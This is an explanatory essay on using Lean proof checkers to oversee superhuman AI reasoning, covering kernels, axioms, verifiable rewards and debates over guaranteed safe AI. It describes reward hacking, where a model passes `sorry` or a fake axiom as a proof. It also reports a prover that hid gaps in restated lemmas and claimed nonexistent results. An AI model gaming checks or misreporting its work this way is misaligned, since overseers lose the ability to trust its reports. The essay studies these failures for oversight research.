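# Formal mathematics as a testbed for overseeing superhuman reasoning

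## What a proof checker certifies and what oversight requires

Formal mathematics means writing theorems and proofs in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians developed it over decades, largely to guard against their own mistakes. It now interests people who work on AI safety because AI models produce proofs that no human found and few humans could follow, and mathematicians accept many of them because a program has checked them. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. The proof was in Lean, the most popular of these formal languages, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people rushed to run checking programs on it.

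Most AI output comes with no such check. A supervisor can reward a model's output, so that training makes similar outputs more likely, or rely on it by running the code or acting on the advice. Neither is safe if the supervisor cannot tell good reasoning from bad. Rewarding a persuasive mistake trains the model to make more of them, and relying on one means running faulty code or acting on bad advice. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

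Scalable oversight refers to methods for reliably supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisor. Some of these methods, such as debate between two models, still rely on a judge who can err. Proof checking removes the need for that judge, at least in deciding whether an argument is valid, because a program with no mathematical insight rejects a flawed proof, however capable its source. Some researchers take this as a model for supervising AI in general. Others think it works only because mathematics is unusual. A third group mainly wants to use mathematics to evaluate other oversight methods, since the right answers are known.

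### How a proof assistant works

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces the idea behind proof checkers to a definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each Aᵢ either is an axiom, which is accepted without proof, or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A person could check such a list by comparing strings of symbols, without understanding the subject, but for serious theorems the list is far too long for anyone to have the patience.

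A proof assistant is software that does this work mechanically. People or AI models write statements and proofs in its formal language, and it checks them. Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Its users share a library called Mathlib, which by October 2026 held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A proof can cite results from the library, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, without proving them again.

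Here is a definition and a theorem in Lean, adapted from the lecture notes of Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if there exists a k such that n = 2k + 1. The second line gives the theorem's name, its statement (`odd 3`) and, after the `:=`, its proof. The formal statement is `odd 3` together with every definition it uses, so changing the first line would change what the theorem means even if the second line stayed the same. The proof consists of the number 1, offered as the required k, and `by decide`, which runs a small program that constructs a proof of 3 = 2 × 1 + 1 by calculation. If 1 is replaced with 2, the right-hand side becomes 5 and Lean rejects the proof. This example comes from a talk, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the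 Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026).

Lean's kernel is the part that rejects invalid proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel only has to confirm that the object has the type in question. Freer and Subramanian put the standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. Programs like `decide`, which Lean users call tactics, are outside the kernel, as is any AI model that writes proofs. These can guess or make mistakes without compromising the check, because the kernel checks the finished object regardless of how it was produced.

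Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a proof that the author means to supply later. It closes any goal whatever, including false ones:

```
theorem four_is_odd : odd 4 := sorry
```

Lean compiles a proof containing `sorry` with a warning and no error. Mathematicians find this useful because they can sketch a long argument and fill in the gaps later, but it means that a file can compile without proving anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's blue double check marks, which show that the kernel has accepted a theorem, still appear when the `sorry` is in another result that the theorem depends on.

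The remedy is a command, `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Behind the scenes `sorry` is itself an axiom, named `sorryAx`, so the command exposes it at any depth. A finished proof in ordinary mathematics should list at most three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one forms a new type by treating related objects as the same, related objects do become equal in it. Lean can build the integers this way, from pairs of natural numbers.
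- `Classical.choice`: from any type that has at least one member, one may take a member without specifying which.

Freer and Subramanian run the command on a short theorem about encryption, which says that encrypting a one-bit message twice with the same key gives back the message. The only axiom in the output is `propext`.

Any other name on the list calls for scrutiny, because Lean lets users declare axioms and cannot check that they are consistent. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) declares the axiom 2 = 3 and uses it to prove that 2 + 2 = 6. The proof replaces each 2 with a 3, which turns the goal into 3 + 3 = 6, and finishes by calculation. Lean raises no error because the conclusion follows from the axiom. But one can also prove without the axiom that 2 + 2 is not 6, so the axiom yields a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

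### Why checking can cost less than finding

To find out whether 1,022,117 is a product of two smaller numbers, someone could try dividing it by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5. They would fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, which works. If they were given the pair 1,009 and 1,013 instead, they could confirm the answer with one multiplication. The pair is a certificate, meaning evidence supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm it.

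The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them grows enormously with the size of the number. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a series published as a challenge to code-breakers. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two 135-digit factors, which he found in September 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. Trying the primes in order would have meant about 2 × 10¹³² failures. Weis used far better methods, but they still took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Checking the answer by long multiplication takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in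 391.

The person who multiplies the factors doesn't need to trust Claude, the factoring software or Weis. If the product is correct, so are the factors, and this would be true even if the model had been careless or hostile.

A formal proof plays the same role for a theorem. Finding it may take years of work or a very capable model, because at each point there are endless possible next steps and most don't lead to a proof. The kernel only checks the steps it is given. Freer and Subramanian compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another checks it, and conclude that even a very complex and unreliable search doesn't lower confidence in what the kernel accepts.

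The kernel also checks every step, which matters as much as the effort checking takes. Zhang and colleagues discuss an organizer who tests a conference schedule for conflicts by picking one of its J requirements at random. A faulty schedule fails this test with a probability of at least 1/J. If there are 200 requirements and one conflict, the organizer has to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Similarly, one bad step can invalidate a proof, and a human referee who checks only a sample of the steps in a long argument may well miss it.

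Writing a formal proof can take far more work than checking it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years to write, by Hales's account. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one recent Lean checker gets through all of Mathlib, the work of more than 700 contributors, in about 100 seconds. But checking a very large proof can still require a powerful computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, generated in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, recalls in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling takes more computation than the kernel's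 check alone, because Lean first has to run all the tactics that construct the proof. Buzzard could check the proof with a bigger computer, but he could not have refereed 13 million lines by eye.

Some true statements may have no proof of manageable length, and some have no proof at all from a given set of axioms. We therefore learn much less when a checker rejects a proof than when it accepts one. A rejection shows that this particular proof fails, but the statement could be false or could just need a better proof.

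### What "the proof checks" means

If Lean accepts a proof and its kernel is sound, then the formal statement follows, by the rules of Lean's logic, from the axioms that `#print axioms` lists. Logicians write this as Γ ⊢ S, where Γ is the list of axioms and S is the formal statement with all its definitions.

If Lean's logic allowed a contradiction, every theorem proved in it would be worthless. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro established that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a certain extension of ZFC, the standard set theory in mathematics, is consistent. The extension adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthened this result by showing that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean if and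 only if it is provable in the extended set theory. So someone who accepts that set theory has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

Three problems are still possible after a proof checker accepts a proof. The checker's kernel may have a bug that lets a bad proof through, so careful users run important proofs through several independently written checkers. The formal statement may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not say what people intended, and the kernel cannot detect this because it checks the proof only against that statement. Finally, the theorem may be true and faithfully stated but unimportant.

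Critics of machine-made proof raise much the same points. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on grounds of specification, regress and utility. DeMillo and Lipton have held since the 1970s that a theorem becomes credible when other mathematicians read, criticize and use it. On that view, even a correct kernel check is a small part of what makes a result worth having. Their objection concerns how much a supervisor has gained once the exact claim above is established, and doesn't challenge the claim itself, which is only about logical consequence.

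### Checkers as a source of reward

A checker can guide a model's training as well as its use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program, rather than a person or another model, decides whether an answer earns reward. The program might compare a final number with the known answer, run tests on code, or pass a proof to Lean. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* that comparing numbers works for school and competition problems, but research mathematics mostly asks for proofs, which give the trainer no number to compare. A proof assistant such as Lean gives feedback on proofs without human labels. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined reinforcement learning with Lean, reached silver-medal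 standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

All such training risks reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the intended task. If a trainer rewarded every Lean file that compiles without an error, a model could earn full reward by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. Banning the word would not be enough, because the model could declare the theorem as an axiom and then cite it. A trainer who inspects the list of axioms would catch both tricks, but a model that also writes the formal statement could still choose an easier theorem than the one intended.

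De Moura warned in his talk that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". The Lean Language Reference similarly classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially "malicious", alongside deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends that a person write the formal statement for such proofs in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that statement.

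## The case that checked proofs make superhuman reasoning trustworthy

A mathematician who follows the Lean reference's advice can use a proof even while treating its author as a possible adversary. Several researchers think people could supervise very capable AI the same way. Brando Miranda, an AI researcher at Stanford, writes in a blog post, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) calls this scalable oversight, because the person no longer has to keep pace with a model through pages of text. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro stress security, writing in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that however intelligent a system becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood".

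Put together, their writings and those of the computer scientist Christian Szegedy give roughly this argument:

1. Finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks. Finding one may take superhuman ability, but checking one does not.
2. The checker is a small program that people control and the model cannot influence.
3. To know what a proof establishes, a person only has to read the formal statement, which is short even when the proof is enormous.
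4. So people can trust an accepted proof as much when it comes from a brilliant or hostile model as when it comes from a weak and honest one.

### What the argument assumes

Tegmark and Omohundro write that proofs are harder to find than to check because the number of candidates grows exponentially with a proof's length, while checking time grows only linearly. They add that a model can shorten the search by splitting the goal into parts. If a proof of length n takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find, one of length 2n takes about 2²ⁿ, but finding its two halves separately takes only about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion.

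This assumes that the question has a proof or disproof of manageable length, but not that the answer is something a program can test directly, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdos*, a test for AI models, requires Lean proofs because most open problems call for a proof of a general statement, and a test that accepts only directly checkable objects has to leave those problems out.

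Small, independent proof checkers predate the idea of using them to supervise AI. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019 draft, published by Springer in 2020), Szegedy points to the kernels of established proof assistants such as HOL Light and Coq, which stay unchanged however much proof-finding software programmers add around them. (Autoformalization means using AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.) Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both a program and the proof that it is safe, but never the proof checker. They point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python. A short program is easier to inspect, but a model with access to the computer could still replace it, so the checker also has to run where the model can't reach it.

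Miranda's example of a short statement is Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean it could read:

```
theorem fermat (n a b c : Nat) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Someone who knows what powers are can check these three lines in a minute, while Anthropic's proof has 13 million. The time saved matters because reviewers' time has become scarce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of AI agents work on optimization theory and physical science, and within weeks had output that they estimate would take them months to review.

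Some statements are less plain than Fermat's. Gusev and Bernal Neira also discuss OpenAI's September 2026 proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took 17 hours. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the claim, and a statement about fluids depends on many more definitions than one about whole numbers. Miranda accepts that the reader must also understand the definitions and assumptions, and warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is "worse than no proof at all". Szegedy foresaw a related danger in training. If a system learns from its own translations and the filter on them is too weak, it learns from mistranslations and its translations get steadily worse.

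Proof checking differs most from human judgment in that trust need not fall as the prover improves. A more capable model can argue more persuasively for a wrong answer, but persuasiveness has no effect on a kernel, which only checks that each step follows the rules of the logic. Suppose p is the chance that the checker accepts an invalid proof, and q the chance that the formal statement fails to say what people meant. The chance that an accepted theorem misleads them is then at most p + q, even if no one can follow the proof. But p and q may rise as the prover improves, because it may also get better at finding a bug in the checker or a reading of the statement that makes the proof easy. The conclusion that trust need not fall therefore depends on having a checker and a statement that hold up against whatever search the model can run.

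It also applies only to the proof, not to the model. Szegedy later became chief scientist at Morph Labs, and TWIML's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) presents his approach as a "robust path toward AI safety". Morph Labs called its version "trustless alignment", since safety would not depend on trusting how the model was trained. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replied that this is boxing, which means policing the boundary between the AI and the world, rather than alignment, which would make that policing unnecessary. Its writer wondered whether the distinction was pedantic. The distinction matters as soon as the model does anything besides submit proofs, because a model that also sends messages or runs code can do harm in ways the kernel doesn't check.

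### A demonstration on open problems

Google DeepMind tried the method at scale on unsolved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AlphaProof Nexus. The user gives it a Lean file that contains a theorem, the definitions it needs and a `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers show which parts of the file the system may edit.

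In the basic version, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem in ordinary language, edits the file and receives Lean's error messages after each edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model records its findings in a comment and a new session starts from the same file. A tool called SafeVerify checks that the model has not changed the original theorem or added an axiom. Many of these loops run in parallel until one produces a proof without `sorry`.

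The full version also lets the loops share a pool of partial proofs and lets the model pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier olympiad system, which may return a proof, a disproof or neither. Lean can't measure how promising an unfinished proof is, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system mostly builds on the highest-ranked. These rankings can be wrong, but a mistake wastes computation and can't make Lean accept a bad proof.

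The team ran the full version on problems from a catalogue of more than 1,200 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The full version attempted all 353 that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026 and solved nine, including two questions from 1970. Two of the nine are variants of the catalogued problems, and one of them was not posed by Erdős himself.

Problem 125 is an example of the work. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, which means that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. It had been open since 1996, and the system proved that the answer is no.

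The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 81 + 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. Their sum is 206, and any sum that uses a larger member of either set is at least 243, so there are no sums from 207 to 242. The proof uses such near-coincidences repeatedly to show that the sums thin out enough for their lower density to be zero.

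Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars in computation, but Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that this leaves out the cost of searching the other 344. When they later ran the basic version on the nine solved problems, it also solved all nine. On six that they compared in detail, the full version cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic version for two of the hardest, including problem 125, but about twice as much for the rest. These reruns are weak evidence of whether the basic version would have found the nine unaided among 353. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any. What got proved thus depended on the strength of the model, although the standard of proof stayed the same.

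Problem 125 also shows that checking can delay a search. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares a later system, h1, with DeepMind's and reports that every h1 attempt at the problem ran into Lean timeouts. A timeout can make researchers miss a theorem but can't lead them to accept a false one.

The second large test used conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). From a corpus of 2,649, Gemini picked 500 that looked interesting and tractable and translated them into Lean. After a software upgrade, 492 remained. To guard against mistranslation, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that people then confirmed were correctly translated and previously unproven. A follow-up, *OEIS Open* (2026), used a much simpler agent and capped spending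 on its full set at $50 per conjecture, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the best-ranked partial proofs for a sample of Erdős problems that the system failed to solve. It often put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` in place of a proof. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was an established result, but the researchers checked and no such result existed. Both moves leave a visible gap in Lean, whereas a busy referee might accept either in an ordinary paper.

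Lean did not catch mistakes in the statements. The system first solved a version of problem 125 in which "density" meant natural density, the limiting share of whole numbers that belong to a set. After the team changed the statement to use lower density, the system solved that version too. Problem 741(i) needed a similar correction. The system also settled a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, people formalized it, and the system proved that it worked.

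In each of these cases the prover had answered an easier or different question, and it took a person to notice. Experts on the team checked the formal statement after every Erdős solution. This supports Miranda's division of labour, but the human share of the work required specialists.

### How far the claim extends

The DeepMind results support the modest claim that, in mathematics, people can rely on proofs from a model that they could not otherwise trust. Szegedy, Miranda, Tegmark and Omohundro all hold this view, and Tsoukalas and colleagues go no further. They describe formal verification as a filter that shows which proofs merit human review. Their May 2026 result, nine solutions out of 353, is already out of date as a measure of ability, because Levent Alpöge published the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. The method still depends on what people have formalized.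 Scientific American reports that Gauss, a system from Math Inc., turned a paper on sphere packing in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, but a member of the team said that many areas still lack the building blocks.

The ambitious claim is that most of what people care about can be stated as a theorem. Szegedy's draft comes close to this by counting anything people can specify precisely as mathematics. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much they can specify precisely, and Szegedy predicts that the method would carry over to the sciences only "once they are formalized". *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, a podcast with Szegedy, who is now at Math Inc., describes a checkable layer beneath all reasoning, with extensions to software, chemistry and parts of biology.

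Tegmark and Omohundro go further and say that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them. Drones and DNA-synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and at the highest level a formal contract might encode basic human values. They admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and would start with easier requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

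Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only reliable route to safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from them. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a malicious AI may find it. But a proof can exist and still be too long to write down. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so no practical proof could check them one at a time. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro can still reply that without a proof, people have to act on evidence that an adversary might have faked.

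*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) concentrates on software. A person writes the specification, and an AI writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. In November 2025, Tegmark gave success rates of 82% in Dafny (a language designed for verified programs), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The British research agency ARIA is funding similar work. In its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, ARIA plans tools that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work, and asks how to widen the range of systems that people can model formally.

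Miranda makes the broadest claim, labeled a "hot take", that even love can in principle be expressed formally, because probability theory is "surprisingly accommodating" and nothing exempts feelings or relationships. But for oversight, someone also has to read the formal expression and recognize it as what they meant. That was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement takes three lines and everyone agrees on what the symbols mean. Miranda leaves that judgment to people, and suspects that knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one".

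## The case that mathematics is an exception

Critics think Miranda's concession about human judgment undermines most of the case. Formalizing a problem lets a program check whether the output follows from the specification, but not whether the specification captures what people want.

The second question is easy to miss in mathematics because the rules of mathematics define its objects. Nothing outside the definition of an odd number could show that definition to be wrong. Mathematicians can still pick a definition they didn't intend, as happened with "density" in Erdős problem 125, but once they agree on one, a proof settles the matter. A definition of "harmless", however, can be wrong even if everyone agrees on it. Suppose an engineer defines a DNA sequence as harmless if it matches nothing on a list of known pathogens, and then proves that a DNA-synthesis machine makes only harmless sequences.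 The proof could be correct and the machine could still make a new, harmful virus.

### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for extending proof beyond mathematics. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

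Because the guarantee is "relative to the world model", the proof establishes only that W implies S, where W is the world model and S is the claim that the system's effects are acceptable. To conclude S, people also need W to be true. In mathematics they can stipulate the axioms, but here W is an empirical claim about machines, bodies and minds. The bound of p + q on the chance that a theorem misleads people therefore gains a third term, r, for the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. A proof checker can't reduce r or q, the chance of a bad specification. One reader of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* worried that most ways of avoiding a catastrophe, as the specification defines it, might still be highly undesirable.

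Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the world model will fail for most of the threats people worry about. He describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory successfully used formal verification to look for design errors in the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered only the internal logic of the design, not the landing or even a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis in which programming and software account for about 20% of the total risk of failure in Mars missions. About half of those missions have failed, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

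Dickson then turns to DNA synthesis, where Dalrymple and colleagues hope to prove that the risk of harm from a requested sequence stays below a conservative bound. He replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating the virus and the body together for years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need initial measurements. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

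Even with a complete proof about a DNA-synthesis machine, the buyer would have to check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or back doors. Mathematics doesn't have this problem because the proof is itself the product, so anyone who downloads the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has no separate object to check.

Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that people can often prove things about a system without simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys mx″ = −kx, where m is the mass, k is the stiffness of the spring and x is the distance from the rest position. The energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the velocity. Its rate of change is v(mx″ + kx), which is zero, so E stays constant. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, and the weight can never get further from its rest position than √(2E/k).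 With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, that limit is 10 centimetres.

The bound fails if somebody pushes the weight, since a push adds energy that the equation leaves out. But an engineer can allow for this. If pushes add at most 3 joules in total, E is at most 4 joules and the weight stays within 20 centimetres. Specialists call a model like this a sound over-approximation, because it permits everything that can really happen and some things that can't. This is a good answer to the part of Dickson's argument that assumes exact simulation, since the world model needn't be precise as long as it errs only by permitting too much.

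How far this goes depends on the system. Omohundro pointed out that engineers already have rules for building safe bridges, and proposed writing them in Lean so that anyone could check whether a design follows them. Another commenter replied that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. So r, like p and q, may rise with the searcher's ability.

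Over-approximation also has a drawback. If a model allows for too many possible behaviors, no action can be shown to be safe. A commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* noted that a world model has to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown software flaw, and that if it can't, nobody will ever get permission to run any code. Human psychology is even harder to model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) as suited to AI systems that might exploit the psychology of anyone who dealt with them directly. A reader asked how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. It is hard to see how anyone could, except by forbidding people to talk to the system.

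AI progress since 2024 has settled less of this dispute than one might expect. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and he thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI has since gone well past that level. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about models and measurements of the physical world, such as what a virus does to a lung, which can't be worked out by proving harder theorems.

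### Whether checking is easier than finding

The case for proof checking also requires that checking a proof be much easier than finding one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". If he is right, people could hand much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems and check the results.

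John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks the belief that checking is easier than finding comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he observes that people who hold this belief usually have NP problems in mind. These are, roughly, the problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, such as factoring or finding a proof of limited length. Their claim is then nearly circular, because it covers only problems defined by being easy to check.

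His example of a problem outside this class is buying a fridge. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he imagines an AI giving him a proof that one particular fridge was best for him according to his own long-term values. A proof assistant could check the steps, but the proof would have to assume something about his values, and he says he doesn't understand them well enough to tell a correct assumption from an incorrect one. Another participant objected that this isn't a computational problem, let alone a hard one, because nobody can describe a calculation, however slow, that would answer it. That seems right, and it means the difficulty is in the specification, since people may not know what to check, rather than in the effort of checking.

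Christiano's best example is a security flaw. He agrees that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has one, but if someone points out a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that conceal malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly easily once someone had pointed it out. He expects AI systems to point out such flaws. He also argues that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, not a guarantee.

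However, a single input that triggers a flaw proves that a program has one. A claim that the program has no flaws covers every possible input, so failing to find a flaw doesn't prove it. A commenter told Christiano that people could fix one reported flaw after another and still have no reason to believe that none was left.

Mathematics has an unusual advantage here because a finite proof can certify a claim about infinitely many numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof can also certify that software is secure, if someone first specifies what "secure" means. Wentworth doubts that this saves much work, because he thinks formally specifying what a program should do takes at least as long as writing it.

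Wentworth later clarified that he doesn't think every important property is hard to verify. His narrower claim is that one hard-to-verify property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it. A critic in the same discussion objected that "easier" had never meant "easy". This distinction allows both men to be partly right. If a piece of research would take people a thousand years and checking it takes 1% of the effort, checking is a hundred times easier but still takes ten years. Christiano's examples are good evidence about how hard checking is relative to doing the research, but oversight depends on the total time checking takes and on whether people know what to look for.

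### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more recent worry in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which discusses how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. Most tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI has advanced rapidly on these. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones, and mention that expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. On this view, the run of AI proofs in 2026 is weak evidence of how AI will do at work that has no checker.

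RLVR is a likely cause, because it gives models the most practice where checkers exist. People's choices about where to use AI may follow the same pattern. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports on an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who find that AI adoption has clustered where people can check the output quickly.

This gap in ability is partly reassuring for oversight, because the reviewers who rejected those papers could tell they were bad and didn't yet need a proof checker's help on that task. But if models got good enough at open-ended work to write papers whose flaws reviewers miss, oversight of that work would fall further behind oversight of formal proofs.

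In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest because experiments or formal methods give feedback on it. He would automate that part first and use the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to judge. This is more promising than waiting for someone to formalize everything, but it doesn't avoid the second question. If an AI proves a theorem about how models behave in training, a person still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions fit real models.

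### What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

Two results from the 1930s often come up as objections to proof-based safety. Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in that system. Alan Turing showed that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including most properties one would call safety.

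Tegmark and Omohundro rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which his incompleteness theorem doesn't contradict. The completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms. The unprovable statement in the incompleteness theorem is true for the ordinary whole numbers but false in some other structure that satisfies the same axioms.

So no AI will ever prove every mathematical truth or correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. But neither theorem prevents a kernel from checking a given proof, because the proof is finite and checking it takes a finite number of steps. For example, a program could try one combination of whole numbers after another and stop if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether such a program would ever stop, but now anyone with a large enough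 computer can check a proof that it won't.

Wentworth used halting as an example of checking being harder than finding, because it is easy to write a program that halts but impossible to decide in general whether a program halts. A commenter on his post replied that "verification" was covering two tasks. Deciding whether a program computes a given function is impossible in general, but checking a proof that it does is easy. A supervisor can ask for the proof and send back any program that comes without one.

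Engineers work around undecidability in much the same way. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who spent twelve years on formal verification, writes that most interesting questions about software with unbounded memory are undecidable. People have nonetheless verified seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C took about 165,000 lines of proof, or roughly 19 per line of code. According to Donaldson, the main obstacle to formal verification has been scaling it up, and he thinks AI may now change that.

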